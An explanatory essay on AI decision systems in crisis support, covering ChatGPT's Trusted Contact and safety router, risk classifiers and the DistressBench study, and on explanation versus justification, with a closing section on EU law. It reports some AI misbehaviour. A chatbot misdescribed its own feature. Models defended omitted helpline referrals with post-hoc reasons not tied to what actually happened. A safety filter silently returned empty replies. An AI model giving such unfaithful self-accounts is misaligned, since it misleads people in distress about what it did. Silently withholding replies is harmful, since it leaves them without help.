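# Explaining AI decisions to people in crisis, and the limits of after-the-fact explanation

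## AI decisions in crisis support and what people are told about them

Technology companies, crisis lines and emergency services use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who may be in danger and what should happen next. Some systems scan chat messages for signs of suicidal thinking. Others reorder a queue so that a counsellor reaches the most urgent person sooner, or prompt an emergency dispatcher during a call. General-purpose chatbots have ended up doing similar work because people confide in them. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce fitting replies to what people type. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent,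 which amounts to more than a million people.

People in crisis usually learn little about the AI decisions that affect them. They may receive notice that a system has decided something, an explanation of what actually led to the decision, or a justification of why it is right, but they often receive only the notice.

### Trusted Contact

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT setting that lets a user name one person whom the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setup, which takes place before any crisis. An adult user enters another adult's email address, and preferably a phone number, in the settings. That person receives an invitation describing the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.

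From then on, automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When it detects this, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to the contact directly, and suggests a few opening lines. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or app notification.

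According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who sees no warning can rely on the fact that the conversation will not go to human review and the contact will not hear about it. Few automated safety systems give the person concerned such a clear signal.

A user who sees the warning, however, knows that something in the conversation triggered the monitoring, but not which passage did so, how close the call was, or what standard the reviewers will apply. OpenAI's description of the procedure does not mention a later message reporting the reviewers' decision, so some users may learn the outcome only when a friend calls. The launch announcement mentions self-harm, while the help page mentions only suicide, so someone who injures themselves without wanting to die cannot tell from the two whether the feature applies to them.

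The contact knows even less. In OpenAI's sample notification, the contact reads that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", and that they are receiving the message because they are the listed contact. The sample includes no transcript or quotation, and no indication of urgency beyond the word "serious". It also includes a caution that the system may have misread the conversation. Instead of reasons, the contact gets advice. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* recommends finding a private moment, asking plainly about suicide, listening without judgement, and calling emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. This approach seems defensible, because a worried friend can act on the advice without knowing which sentence triggered the alert, and the user keeps some privacy. The drawback is that the friend has to find out how urgent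 the matter is by asking.

The reviewers are the only people in the chain who can read what the person wrote, so only they can check the automated judgement against the conversation.

None of this helps people who have never heard of the setting. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (14 September 2026) reports that the journalist Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor and several other users had never seen an alert about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it first replied that she might be thinking of another app, then described the feature correctly when pressed. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts, and that adoption had been good, but gave no numbers.

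When someone is already in distress, it is late to suggest the setting. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, found the steps simple but thought she might have struggled to follow them if very upset. People in her focus groups, many of whom live with suicidal thoughts, had asked for this kind of option so that they could set it up while thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, raised the harder problem that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and that a prompt to name a friend may not overcome that belief.

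### The safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router that, unlike Trusted Contact, did not even warn the person concerned. The router examined each ChatGPT message and could send an emotional or sensitive one to a different language model from the one the user had picked. Many paying users strongly preferred a particular model, often the older GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement on 28 September that switching was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

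OpenAI had given its reasons earlier that month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It reported that its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, apply safety guidelines more consistently than its quicker chat models and are harder to manipulate. It therefore planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

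Users were still furious. One, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model menu that had become just for show. Nield added that users could not turn the routing off and could not easily tell when a switch had happened. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that OpenAI had not made clear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the change.

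OpenAI defended the switch, but much of the anger was about users not being able to see it, which neither the September announcement nor Turley's statement defends. One possible defence, which OpenAI did not make, is that a banner saying a message looked distressed might embarrass the writer or put them off writing another.

Disclosure on request is also limited because users have to suspect a switch before they can ask about one, and The Decoder reported that asking was the only way to find out. If the router handles every message separately, the question "which model is this?" is itself a new, fairly unemotional message that may go to a different model. Turley's statement doesn't specify whether the answer would describe the model now answering or the one that wrote the previous, sensitive reply. In NPR's exchange a year later, the chatbot at first failed to find a feature of its own product,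 which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a chatbot's answers about itself.

The rule has hardly changed since. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that sensitive messages would now go to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which was faster and, according to OpenAI, handled them as well as the reasoning model did. The same entry repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, and the notes record no change to that practice up to August 2026. The models, however, have changed. In February 2026 OpenAI retired both GPT-5 Instant and GPT-4o, the model many of the complainants wanted back. The notes do not name a successor to answer distressed messages, and a user today would struggle to tell from the notes whether the routing still happens.

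### How a system comes to raise a flag

Both features rely on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. A typical classifier for suicide risk takes a message or a stretch of conversation and produces a risk score, a number that rises with the estimated likelihood of danger. The operator sets a threshold, and the system acts only when the score is above it. This can result in false alarms, where the system flags someone who is not at risk, and missed cases, where a person at risk scores below the threshold.

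Messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts are rare, which makes it hard to choose the threshold at which a classifier should flag them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in every million. Suppose, with invented but generous figures, that a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it finds 450 real cases, misses 50 and raises 9,995 false alarms, so only about 4 in 100 flags are correct. If a higher threshold cuts the wrongly flagged share to 0.1% but the classifier then catches only 70% of the real cases, false alarms drop to about 1,000 and roughly a quarter of flags are correct, but missed cases triple to 150.

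OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company wrote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

How many false alarms a system should tolerate depends on what a flag triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it irritates them for a moment. Messaging their brother can do much more harm, which is presumably why OpenAI has human reviewers check the flag first. Reviewers can discard false alarms, but they can't catch missed cases because they never see unflagged conversations.

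Danger is hardest to detect when it emerges gradually. In May 2026 the Seattle company Mpathic tested six major models with benchmarks that clinicians helped design. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled with risk that was subtle or built up over a long conversation. That same month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that a specialised model writes and ChatGPT consults when a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. In the company's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the signs were spread across several conversations.

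The summaries make decisions harder to explain afterward. The model may reply cautiously to an innocent-looking question because of a summary of something the person wrote last week, and an explanation that cited only the current message would then be wrong. The summary may also be wrong. OpenAI's evaluators rated the summaries 4.34 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for errors, and the announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct a summary.

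### Six kinds of decision and three kinds of reader

Risk scores are used in several decisions, and a single conversation can involve more than one of them. Trusted Contact, for example, combines a flag with an alert to a third party, and ChatGPT may also show a helpline number.

| Decision | What the system does | Who may want to know why |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marks a message or a person for closer attention | The person flagged; the reviewer who opens the case |
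| Ranking a queue | Moves one waiting person ahead of another | Counsellors; the people waiting |
| Refusing | Withholds all or part of an answer | The person who asked |
| Referring to a helpline | Displays a number or a link | The person in distress |
| Alerting a third party | Sends a message to a friend, relative or parent | The person in distress; whoever receives the alert |
| Advising a dispatcher | Suggests what kind of emergency a call concerns | The dispatcher |

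The safety router does not fit the list neatly. It is best understood as a flag that automatically switches the reply to another model, without a human reviewing the case.

The people in the right-hand column fall into three groups with different needs. The affected person is the one the system makes a decision about. This is often the user, but sometimes someone else, such as a neighbour, makes the emergency call. Affected people know their own situation best and could correct a misreading at once if they knew of it, but they may be frightened, exhausted or barely able to read a paragraph. Trained responders, meaning counsellors, dispatchers and reviewers, can learn in advance what a score means and can often check it against the conversation in front of them, but they are short of time and usually have another case waiting. The friend or relative who receives an alert knows the person well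 but knows nothing about the system.

A single explanation will rarely serve all three. Take the phrase that pushed a score over the threshold. Highlighting it for a reviewer saves reading time. Sending it to a friend breaks a confidence. Showing it to the person who wrote it might let them clear up a misunderstanding, or might teach them that candour has consequences. (Some users already react badly when a chatbot refuses them without giving a reason.)

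### Recognising a crisis and referring it

In October 2026, the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to resources, even though referral to a helpline looks like the simplest decision on the list. The findings match those of *DistressBench* (2026), a Scale AI study by Rein, Oathout and colleagues that is more careful than the TIME headline.

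Rein and colleagues had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of things a good reply should do, and the clinicians revised and finalised it. The researchers ran 25 models through every conversation three times. A panel of three language models, including at least one of the 25 being tested, marked each item as met or not. The researchers had checked the panel's verdicts against clinicians' judgments. The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks and the best earned 88.4%.

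The widely repeated figure of 35.3% is a conditional rate, based only on conversations in which a model met every item for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of those 36,337 conversations, the model still missed at least one item about resources, such as a particular crisis line or safety step. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

A reply could fail for missing one item on a clinician's list and still offer help. The researchers examined 200 of the failures, using a language model to sort them first and having one author check a portion. They found that 94.5% contained some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. Applying the other 5.5% to the headline rate, the models recognised a crisis but offered no route to a human in roughly 2 cases out of 100. More often, the guidance was generic or incomplete, or a referral appeared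 early in the conversation but not in the last reply, the only one the panel marked.

Those 36,337 conversations are about two thirds of the ones in which a model could have passed both tests. In the remaining third, the model missed something about the crisis itself. Some of these misses are due to the marking, since clinicians agreed on only 75% of the recognition items. This seems to be mostly because the guidelines were unclear about whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it. Although the study is good evidence of what models leave out, it is weak evidence of what happens to real people afterwards. The conversations were simulations built around American services, and longer replies tended to score higher.

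One model in the study returned no text at all in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because a safety filter had intervened. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which someone grew steadily more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide, so it mostly intervened in the wrong conversations. A person using the model would have seen an empty reply, with no sign that a decision had been made.

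Rein and colleagues also tried to find out why the models left things out. They showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one that had missed an item and one that had met it, and asked which was the better message to send. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the item after reading the item, but had not chosen that reply beforehand. When asked for reasons, the models often defended the omission, doing so in 39.4% of cases where the missing item was a resource. But the original replies were months old by then, and the researchers do not treat these explanations as an account of what had produced the replies. When they gave a model its own description of what had gone wrong, its next attempt met the item only 53.2% of the time. Someone who asked a chatbot why it had not given them a number to call might well get a similar answer, fluent and perhaps reasonable,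 with no assurance that it describes what happened.

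## Explanation, justification and notice

Someone who asks a chatbot why it left out a helpline number may want an explanation and get a justification. The two are easy to confuse because "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Physics explains how planets came to be round, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers had a use for round ones.

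### Definitions

An operator gives notice by telling a person only that a system has made, or may make, a decision about them. An explanation describes what actually led the system to its decision. A justification gives reasons why the decision is right by some standard, whether or not the system used that standard to reach it.

This use of "justification" follows Biran and Cotton's 2017 survey, *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. As Miller reports their definition, a justification shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to describe how the system reached it. When the system actually applied the standard, one sentence can serve as both explanation and justification.

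Researchers differ over what needs justifying. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, apply the term to a prediction, where a justification gives people without technical training grounds to trust or doubt it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, cite the pair's earlier work as a rare case of a clear definition. That work distinguished how a system arrived at a prediction from why anyone should believe it. Malgieri (2021), in *"Just" Algorithms*, applies the term to a whole system, whose operator has to show in practical terms that it is not unfair, discriminatory, obscure or unlawful.

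Whether a prediction is right, whether the decision based on it is right, and whether the system works well overall are separate questions. A classifier may correctly classify a caller as in danger, but moving her up the queue may still be a mistake if it delays help for someone in greater danger. The prediction and the decision may also both be right in her case even though the system regularly fails another group of callers.

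Philosophers of science have long made a similar distinction between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). A chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream. The dream explains where the idea came from, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies the distinction to judges. Bias and intuition may influence a judge, but a written judgment rests on legal sources, and nobody expects it to describe what happened in the judge's brain.

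*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) relies on a version of the distinction between explanation and justification from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John gives blood because the transfusion service will test it for a disease he thinks he has. His reason completely explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have run the same test without putting anyone else at risk.

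Lawyers have asked whether companies that make automated decisions about people owe them notice, an explanation or a justification. Storm and Moerel (2019), in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, say companies owe all three, though they call notice "information".

### A caller moves up the queue

Suppose a helpline asks people to type a few lines while they wait. A classifier scores each message from 0 to 100, and the software moves anyone whose message scores above 80 ahead of the rest. A caller named Ruth writes that she is alone and doesn't feel safe tonight. Her message scores 86, so she moves from ninth place in the queue to second.

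| | What the helpline could tell Ruth | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Our software has moved you up the queue. You are now second. | The software did not move her. |
| Explanation | The software gave your message 86 out of 100, and it moves up anyone above 80. Your words about not feeling safe raised the score most. | Something else in the message produced the score. |
| Justification | We answer people in immediate danger first, because waiting could harm them most. You told us you don't feel safe tonight. | The rule is a bad one, or Ruth is not in immediate danger. |

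The helpline can check the notice against a log. A supervisor who had Ruth's message and the helpline's policy could write the justification without knowing that a classifier exists. The explanation is harder to support. Its first sentence, about the score and the threshold, comes straight from the software's records, but the claim about which words mattered most requires evidence about the inside of the classifier, or at least about how the score changes when the words change.

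Whether an explanation is good also depends on the comparison the person has in mind. According to Miller, people rarely ask just why something happened; they ask why it happened instead of something else they expected. Ruth might wonder why she is second and not ninth, or why she is not first. Her score and the threshold explain why she is not ninth, but the reason she is not first depends on somebody else's score.

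Explaining to the man who was second why Ruth overtook him would mean mentioning her message, which he has no right to read. The helpline can still tell him that it answers people in immediate danger first. A justification of this kind is easier to share than an explanation because it can leave out the private facts of the case, but he then has to trust that Ruth's case fits the rule.

### The Trusted Contact message

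OpenAI's sample message to a trusted contact, the friend or relative a ChatGPT user has named in advance, mixes notice, explanation and justification. The statement that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" is mainly a notice. It is also the beginning of an explanation, since it names the topic that set off the alert, but it omits the passage and the strength of the signal. The phrase "serious safety concern" suggests a standard, but the contact cannot judge whether the conversation met it without knowing what OpenAI counts as serious, so this is at most the beginning of a justification.

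The contact also learns that they received the message because they are the listed contact. This fully explains why OpenAI wrote to this person and not to another, which is a very small matter. It also partly justifies writing to them, because the user chose them.

The caution that the system may have misread the conversation concerns how far to trust the rest, and is not an explanation, a justification or a notice. The advice on how to start a conversation also falls outside the three definitions, though it may well be the part the contact uses.

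### Hard cases

Suppose the classifier gave Ruth a score of 86 because of her dialect. In its training data, people who wrote as she does were in danger unusually often, and her words about not feeling safe hardly affected the score. Ruth is in fact in danger, so the flag is correct.

The explanation in the table is now false. Ruth's place in the queue is still justified, since the helpline answers people in danger first and she is in danger, but the system's prediction was right only by coincidence. The system itself is no longer justified, because someone in equal danger who writes standard English will wait longer, and someone in no danger who shares Ruth's dialect will be answered sooner.

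Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors and then marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood the program would trust it less, and Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding is not enough for trust. That seems correct, but the example also supports explanation, since people would find out that they should not trust the program by understanding it.

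Now suppose the classifier used sensible cues, and a supervisor who never saw the score reads Ruth's message the next morning. The supervisor concludes that Ruth belonged near the front because she was alone and felt unsafe. This is a sound justification, even though it came late and from someone who had no part in the decision. Babic and colleagues compare such justification to the work of an appeals court, which examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons hold up and does not try to find out what motivated the judge.

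If the supervisor tells Ruth "we moved you up because you were alone", the supervisor is making a claim about what happened without knowing whether it is true. "You belonged near the front because you were alone" would be honest. The difference in wording is slight, and a tired person reading a chat is unlikely to notice it.

In Trusted Contact, human reviewers decide whether the message goes out. A reviewer's reason for finding the conversation serious is only an after-the-fact justification of the automated flag, but it is part of the explanation of why the message was sent. When a person makes the final decision and records why at the time, the operator can choose to give at least part of the real explanation.

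Some true accounts could never serve as reasons. A printout of every multiplication the classifier performed on Ruth's message would be accurate and complete, but too fine-grained to mean anything to her, even if it contains a good reason. Babic and colleagues give the example of a child who has thrown a rock at a window. A parent who asks for an explanation does not want to hear about the movement of the child's left arm.

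A software fault can explain a decision without justifying it. Suppose the program put Ruth second because it sorts callers by postcode when scores are missing, and she had left her postcode blank. Anyone can understand this, but nobody would accept it as a reason for answering her before someone else. It is still an excellent explanation, because the helpline now knows what to repair and the callers who waited know what to complain about.

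### The argument for justification

Górski argues that when banks use AI to score applicants for credit, customers need justification more than technical explanation. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. Explanation, in the sense that AI researchers give the word, is a technical product. It arose from the needs of developers and answers them.
2. A customer who faces a company's decision needs knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the decision and protect their interests.
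3. Raw output from explanation methods does not give them that knowledge, and neither does a bare statement that the company used AI.
4. The company therefore owes the customer a legal justification as well, meaning the facts of the case, the rules that apply to it, and an argument that connects them.

Most of the evidence is about how people react to explanations. When researchers showed lawyers passages in which the fragments that had mattered most to a classifier were marked, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. These are educated people with time to think, so someone in distress is unlikely to understand the explanations better.

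The claim about developers adds little to the argument, because a tool made for one group can turn out to be useful to another. The argument depends mostly on the claim about raw output, which doesn't apply to the explanation in Ruth's table, because somebody rewrote the output there as two plain sentences. Górski's evidence shows that companies should translate their explanations into plain language and add justifications, but it does not show that a translated explanation would be useless.

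Górski largely accepts this, despite the paper's title. Górski warns against abandoning explanations altogether and calls for a broad right that covers both technical explanation and legal justification.

Perhaps the best part of the argument is an analogy with expert witnesses. A Polish court may rely on an expert's opinion without being bound by it, but it cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert has decided the matter. The same standard should apply to a bank that relies on a credit score and, by extension, to a helpline. The helpline could then never justify a decision just by telling someone "Our software flagged you," however accurate the software was.

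The argument for justification applies to different people in crisis work than in credit. A refused borrower knows about the refusal and has time to contest it. In crisis work, Ruth got what she would have asked for, while the people with the most reason to demand a justification are those the software left waiting, who may not know that it ranked them. People cannot ask for reasons for a decision they don't know about, so the case for justification depends on notifying them first.

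Babic and colleagues reach a similar but more radical conclusion by a different route. They argue that after-the-fact explanation methods are supposed to reveal the motivating reason behind a decision but cannot, because they only build a simple approximation of a complicated model. People can manage without knowing that reason. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades because of trials and the institutions that run them, even though scientists are still working out how it relieves pain. The moral question is whether there are good enough reasons for a decision's benefits and harms, and those reasons do not depend on how the model works.

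Babic and colleagues also use a queue as their main example. Tom, who is Black, needs a kidney, and an algorithm has ranked him 57th out of 100 patients. All fifty white patients, who are older and in poor health, come before all fifty Black patients, who are younger and in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, although they allow that a purely random draw might be defensible in some settings. People can see that the order needs justifying without knowing how the algorithm works. To decide whether it is acceptable, someone has to weigh need, the chance of a successful transplant and equal treatment, and Babic and colleagues want humans to do this.

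### Checking that the system used the standard

The main objection is that a justification can describe a standard the system never applied. The helpline announces that people in immediate danger go first. If the classifier actually favours a dialect or longer messages, the announcement is sincere and reasonable but has no connection with the order in which people get through. On this view, nobody can tell whether this is happening without a faithful explanation.

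Washington, D.C., dismissed some teachers partly on the output of a secret and complicated rating model, and the teachers could find nobody to explain it. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) recounts that Sarah Bax, a maths teacher and colleague of theirs, asked the city how it could justify judging people by a measure it was unable to explain. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a company can also give a rational-sounding basis for an indefensible decision to stop people from questioning it, for instance by citing a respectable factor that stands in for a forbidden one.

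One reply is that the helpline's results can be checked without examining the classifier's workings. If its standard is danger, independent judges can assess how much danger callers were in and compare their assessments with the queue. Babic and colleagues suggest checking in this way whether a hospital that says it treats the sickest patients first actually does so. In an invented example, counsellors who have not seen the scores pick out 200 past callers who were in immediate danger, 100 of whom write in Ruth's dialect. If the software moved up 90 of those 100 but only 60 of the others, the helpline is not applying its standard evenly.

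That is a strong reply about the system as a whole, but it has two gaps. First, somebody had to think of sorting the callers by dialect, out of countless ways to sort them, and a faithful explanation of a few cases would have suggested where to look. Second, the figures show that the software missed 50 people who should have moved up, but a caller who knows only the totals cannot tell whether she was one of them.

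Defenders of justification also point out that people are opaque. Human decision-makers often do not know their own motives, and courts deal with this by judging the reasons they give. The comparison with AI is fair up to a point, but Babic and colleagues themselves note that an appeals court would certainly want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A judge who publishes reasons also has some cause to stick to them in the next case, whereas a classifier will go on scoring messages the same way whatever its operator writes about it.

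If a counsellor reads the message and makes a fresh decision by applying the helpline's standard directly, it no longer matters what the classifier was responding to. Ruth gets such a decision within minutes, because the counsellor who answers will soon judge how urgent her situation is, but the person still in ninth place may wait an hour for one.

As a compromise, Vredenburgh suggests publishing the general rule without explaining the history of each decision. For example, the Australian government looked for overpaid welfare benefits with an algorithm that spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. Many people on benefits do seasonal or irregular work, so the algorithm credited them with income in periods when they had earned little or nothing, which led to mistaken debt notices. Anyone who knows the rule can see this mistake without studying individual cases.

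A general rule of that kind is an explanation, though, because it describes what the system does. That rule was easy to state, but a modern text classifier follows no rule that a person could write in a sentence, so a simplified rule has to stand in for it. Vredenburgh thinks such simplifications can be produced with few resources. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that most of them are reliable only for cases close to the one they were built around and are misleading about the system overall. Babic and colleagues think the approach is bound to fail. How far Vredenburgh's compromise works for crisis systems therefore depends on how good the simplified rules are, which is a factual question.

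In the meantime, an operator can limit its claims to what its evidence supports. A helpline that has compared its queue with counsellors' judgements may say that its software usually moves people in danger forward, but it has no grounds for telling Ruth which of her words moved her forward.

### What an explanation does for a person

Vredenburgh bases her case for a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to put their interests to those with power over them, plan around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh argues that this interest is weighty enough to support a right in institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot realistically avoid. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* is the extreme case, because nobody will tell him the rules or the charge and so he can neither obey the one nor contest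 the other.

Kyle Behm's case is more ordinary. He applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened to an applicant with a different father. Most people who learned of a red score would not know it was worth complaining about unless they also knew why the employer thought the test mattered.

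That last requirement shows how much of the dispute is about words. Vredenburgh's "normative explanation" consists of the rule and the main reasons for it, so in the terms used here it is a justification. For planning, Vredenburgh would add general facts about what tends to produce a good outcome. Vredenburgh expressly does not ask for the causal history of each decision, and says people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing the motives behind a particular case. On this point, Vredenburgh and Górski agree more than the titles of their papers suggest.

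Vredenburgh's argument fits some crisis services better than others. Calling a helpline is voluntary, although a person in danger may feel they have little choice. A service that can contact someone's family or send the police more clearly has the kind of power Vredenburgh has in mind. The idea that people can use the rules to plan is harder to apply to crisis services. A borrower who learns that banks count debt against applicants can pay some off, which benefits both the borrower and the bank, but no helpline wants callers to try to raise their risk scores. Knowing the rules can still help in a modest way, because people who know that a helpline answers those in immediate danger first have a reason to say plainly that they are in danger.

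Górski cites Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen's *Explanation and Agency* (2022) on the ethical basis of the right. They do not think that machines create a special duty to explain. An overworked doctor who phones to announce heart surgery without giving a reason wrongs the patient just as much as a computer would. Jongepier and Keymolen are concerned with deliberative agency, a person's ability to form judgements and plans for reasons of their own, which depends on knowing certain things. They hold that a person has a right to such knowledge when it is important to their life and some person or institution is responsible for providing it.

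They support this with a comparison to lying. A lender who believes a false promise of repayment agrees to a loan but is actually giving the money away, so the liar has deprived the lender of the choice. They think withholding important reasons can also deprive people of a choice, as can giving a patient a technical account that means nothing to them. They want people to receive reasons that answer "what for?", which again sounds like justification. But the comparison with lying also requires the reasons to be the real ones, which justification alone does not.

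Whether a person needs the real reasons depends on what they have to decide. While Ruth waits, she has to decide whether to stay on the line, and for that she needs to know how long the wait will be. The reason she moved up hardly matters to her. But a ChatGPT user whose sister received an alert yesterday has to decide whether to keep her as a contact, what to say to her, and whether to write as openly again. The sensible choices depend on whether the alert came from a misread joke or an accurate reading of a bad night. OpenAI could tell the user that it alerts contacts when it finds a serious safety concern. This might be a fine justification, but it wouldn't help the user choose. This seems to be the clearest case in which a justification can't replace an explanation, and it arises after the emergency, when the person is able to use the explanation.

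Other philosophers doubt that such interests justify a general right. Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that an explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is true and they can check it. Requiring such explanations makes decisions worse when decision-makers have to discover the criteria for a good decision as they go. The interest in self-advocacy therefore cannot support a general right alone, and any claim people have to a full explanation rests on legality, fairness or trust. An experienced counsellor might be discovering criteria in this way when they sense that a caller is worse than their words suggest. A helpline that uses a threshold of 80 has chosen its criterion in advance and can disclose it without making its decisions less accurate. Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation* (2025), arguing that a general right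 is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

### Justifying a system in public

In *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021), Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose that an operator should publish what a system is for, how its success is measured and how well it does. If the goal is a proper one and tests show that the system meets it well enough, the operator has justified the system's decisions collectively, without explaining any of them individually.

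A helpline could do this on a single web page. The page might state that the helpline aims to answer people in immediate danger within two minutes, that counsellors check a sample of calls every month, and that last month the helpline met the target for 93% of the people the counsellors judged to be in danger. Ruth and the man she overtook could both read the page before they needed to call, and it would reveal nothing about either of them.

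Publishing a system's goal also gives outsiders a basis for challenging it. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and fears that opaque systems could make this impossible. If a goal is published, outsiders can at least see when it changes. Babic and colleagues describe a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, finds that the result is racially unequal, and switches to treating the poorest. The final totals may look balanced, but patients would have a fair complaint if the hospital didn't disclose the switch or could give no reason for it. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would require developers to justify high-risk systems before anyone uses them.

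Collective justification depends on honest tests, and it has to include the people the system serves badly. The figure for callers who write in one dialect could be much lower than the 93% average, so the helpline would also have to publish results by group. Even then, the seven in every hundred who waited too long would learn only that a reasonable policy had failed in their case. Some might accept that, but anyone who wanted to know whether the helpline should have answered her sooner would need someone to read what she wrote.

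## What the law entitles a person to be told

In the European Union, people have a legal right to an explanation when software alone makes an important decision about them. California and New York have passed laws on chatbots and suicide that entitle users to a notice and a referral to a crisis line, but not to an explanation of what prompted the referral.

The EU's rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data, and the AI Act, which governs AI systems and sets the heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. The American laws are California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions, both as enacted in 2025.

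| Rule | What the person receives | Who must provide it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of fully automated decisions, with general information about their logic | The organisation using the data | On collecting data from the person; normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Explanation, on request | The organisation using the data | Normally within a month |
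| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that they are dealing with an AI system | The system's provider | At the first interaction |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them | The organisation using the system | No fixed time |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation, on request, and perhaps some justification | The organisation using the system | No fixed time |
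| California, SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; a crisis referral | The chatbot's operator | Referral when the user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| New York's law | Notice that the companion is not human; a crisis referral | The chatbot's operator | Notice at the start, at most daily, and every three hours; referral on detection |

### A phone contract in Vienna

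Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

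In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what that phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. The Viennese court handling the case saw clear signs that this account did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

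That court's expert thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

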